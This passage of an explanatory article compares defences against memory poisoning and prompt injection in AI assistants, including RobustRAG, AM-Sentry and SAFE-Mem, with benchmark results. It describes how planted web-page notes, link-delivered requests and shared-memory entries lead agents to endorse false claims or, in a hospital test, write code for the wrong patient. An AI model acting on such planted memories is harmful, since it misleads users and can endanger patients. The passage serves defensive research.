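RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues presented in 2024, applies a related idea to outside documents. The model answers the question from each passage separately and the software then combines the answers, so a planted passage cannot change how the model reads the others. If the software takes the most common answer from ten pages, and seven accurate pages support the right one, three planted pages cannot change the result. This guarantee does not depend on recognising the planted text, which makes it useful against falsehoods in ordinary wording. But it does not help where accurate pages are scarce, as with Germain's hot dog championship, and answering from one page at a time makes it harder to combine facts that appear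 on different pages.

AM-Sentry uses a language model to review each memory at retrieval, before the agent sees it. The model discards memories that are irrelevant to the question, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. Adding this screen to the strictest saving rules reduced the overall attack success rate to below 12% for three models and to 20% for Llama. With the weakest model, the screen made up for much of what the saving rules had missed.

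### Limits on what an entry may authorise

A person can remember what a salesman said without treating it as their own opinion. Li and colleagues designed SAFE-Mem to make the same distinction. It gives each stored claim a kind, from the least binding to the most: a description, an attribute, a preference, a rule or a permission. It also gives the claim an authority, which depends on where it came from. The user's own words can establish anything up to a permission, but a web page can only establish a description of what the page says. The claim then counts as the weaker of the two:

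$$\text{level}=\min(\text{kind},\text{authority})$$

The marketer's note has the kind "preference", but it came from a web page, so it counts only as a description. When the shop owner asks which software to buy, SAFE-Mem should classify the question as one that depends on her preferences and leave the note out. The note is available if she asks what was written about her on the web page. SAFE-Mem also passes a page's low authority on to anything the model derives from it. A claim can gain authority only if the user explicitly asks the assistant to keep it.

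Li and colleagues compared this design with six other defences on MPBench. One of them, TMA-NM, is a strict filter that withholds everything derived from outside content. Another, MemLineage, uses provenance only to block sensitive actions. The researchers measured how often an answer endorsed or acted on a planted memory, and how often the agent could recall something the user had explicitly asked it to remember:

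| Defence | GPT-5.6-terra: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.6-terra: requested memories recalled | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-4o-mini: requested memories recalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 49.8% | 79.5% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% | 70.3% | 41.0% | 73.5% |
| MemLineage | 24.6% | 72.3% | 45.4% | 81.1% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 6.2% | 85.9% |

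The strict filter, TMA-NM, stopped nearly all the attacks but also lost most of the memories users wanted to keep. With GPT-5.6-terra, the agent recalled about 189 of 249 requested memories without a defence and about 24 with the filter. On Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, recall fell from over 70% to about 2%.

The filter lost so much because users in this benchmark usually asked the agent to remember something while a document or email was also in view, and TMA-NM treated the result as outside content. In a separate test on long conversations between two people, with no outside documents, the filter made almost no difference to accuracy. A user who types facts about herself, such as that she is vegetarian, should therefore lose little, but one who asks an assistant to remember details from emails, such as deadlines, could lose nearly everything. Such requests are a large part of what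 an office assistant's memory is for.

SAFE-Mem avoids this by separating the user's sentences from the document's. It does not try to keep planted claims out of the store. With GPT-5.6-terra, it saved them in 38% of attacks, but they reached the model only 1.1% of the time when the attacker's intended question was asked. When Li and colleagues rewrote the attacks to target parts of the design, the success rate changed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

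Many documents in the benchmark merely suggested something about the user. Under SAFE-Mem, the agent still stated the suggestion as fact in about half of these cases with both GPT models, compared with about 5% for the strict filter. SAFE-Mem also relies on a model to judge what the user asked to keep, and the model's judgements matched human labels for only 84% of sentences. It does not cover false facts that need no special authority, such as a wrong opening time on a web page.

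The companies' summary buttons would be a harder case for SAFE-Mem, because their requests arrive as the user's words, which have full authority. The software could treat these requests differently only if it recorded that the text came from a link rather than the user's keyboard.

Limits on authority can also apply to actions. Li and colleagues tested a hospital agent whose users shared one memory. One user had planted records there to make the agent confuse two patients. Under SAFE-Mem, the agent still wrote code for the wrong patient in 72% of cases, but the software blocked all of it because the patient number came only from another user's entries. SAFE-Mem removed 2% of the memories that ordinary questions would have used, compared with 39% for A-MemGuard and 70% for TMA-NM. Blocking the code keeps the wrong record from reaching the doctor but does not by itself retrieve the right one.

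Anthropic's response to MemoryTrap also reduced what a memory could do. According to OWASP, version 2.1.50 of Claude Code removed users' memories from the system prompt, the part of the model's input that holds its most authoritative instructions. OWASP's co-lead calls this the right fix for the route Cisco found. OpenAI runs a separate check before a dot acts, and Google asks users to confirm sensitive actions. Both measures also limit the damage after a false entry has reached the model.

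### The user's vigilance and the vendor's

Confirmations, notices and review pages require users to consider whether an entry belongs in memory, which Otto never does with his notebook. These defences add safety by making users' endorsement of entries less automatic. The Waterloo experiments suggest that a warning can help people reject a false entry, at least when they still remember the true ones.

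Only the user can check some memory entries. If an entry says the shop owner likes a company, a filter can only show that the claim came from a web page, which doesn't make it false. Asking her takes a few seconds and settles the matter.

Filters, comparisons between entries and limits on authority leave automatic endorsement intact. Like the guards Parsell had in mind, they work without the owner's attention. So do most of OWASP's nine guidelines, as Velida quotes them, which cover encryption, scanning new memories, separating users, limiting how long data stays, recording sources and stopping an agent from treating its own output as trusted memory. People are involved mainly in reviewing high-risk actions and verifying memories that could have a large effect, and the reviewer could be a member of a company's staff instead of the user.

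When users can't see the defences, they have to trust the vendor as well as the memory store, and they have little to base that trust on. AM-Sentry's strictest rules let in 15% of planted memories with some models and 77% with another, but a product with such rules would show the user the same memory page in either case. Microsoft describes what its checks do but not how often they work. Employers' security staff can at least check the logs for changes, while someone with a personal account mostly has to rely on what the vendor says.

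Defences that users cannot see can also fail by removing too much. A filter as strict as TMA-NM could make an assistant's memory like a notebook that is often missing, which Clark and Chalmers doubted would count as part of Otto's memory. The user might still trust every entry she was shown, even though most of what she had asked the assistant to keep never came up. She would probably blame the assistant's poor memory, since nothing would tell her that a security filter was responsible.

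A vendor could combine the two approaches by asking the user only when an entry from outside is about to affect a decision. The shop owner's assistant could save the note with its source attached. When she asked about accounting software, it could tell her that a web page had described her as preferring a certain company and ask whether this was true. She would get fewer questions than if the assistant asked before every save, because many entries never become relevant, and she would have a reason to care about the answer. OWASP similarly recommends that an agent need two signals before it uses a high-impact memory, such as a good provenance score and a person's verification.

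This would still depend on her answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when a user agrees to an assistant's suggestion to remember a page's recommendation, she gives it the authority of her own words. Their tests, like those of AM-Sentry and A-MemGuard, used no human participants, so they do not measure how often people would agree out of habit. In the user study of references, participants seldom looked at ChatGPT's sources, so many users might also approve a memory entry without checking its source.
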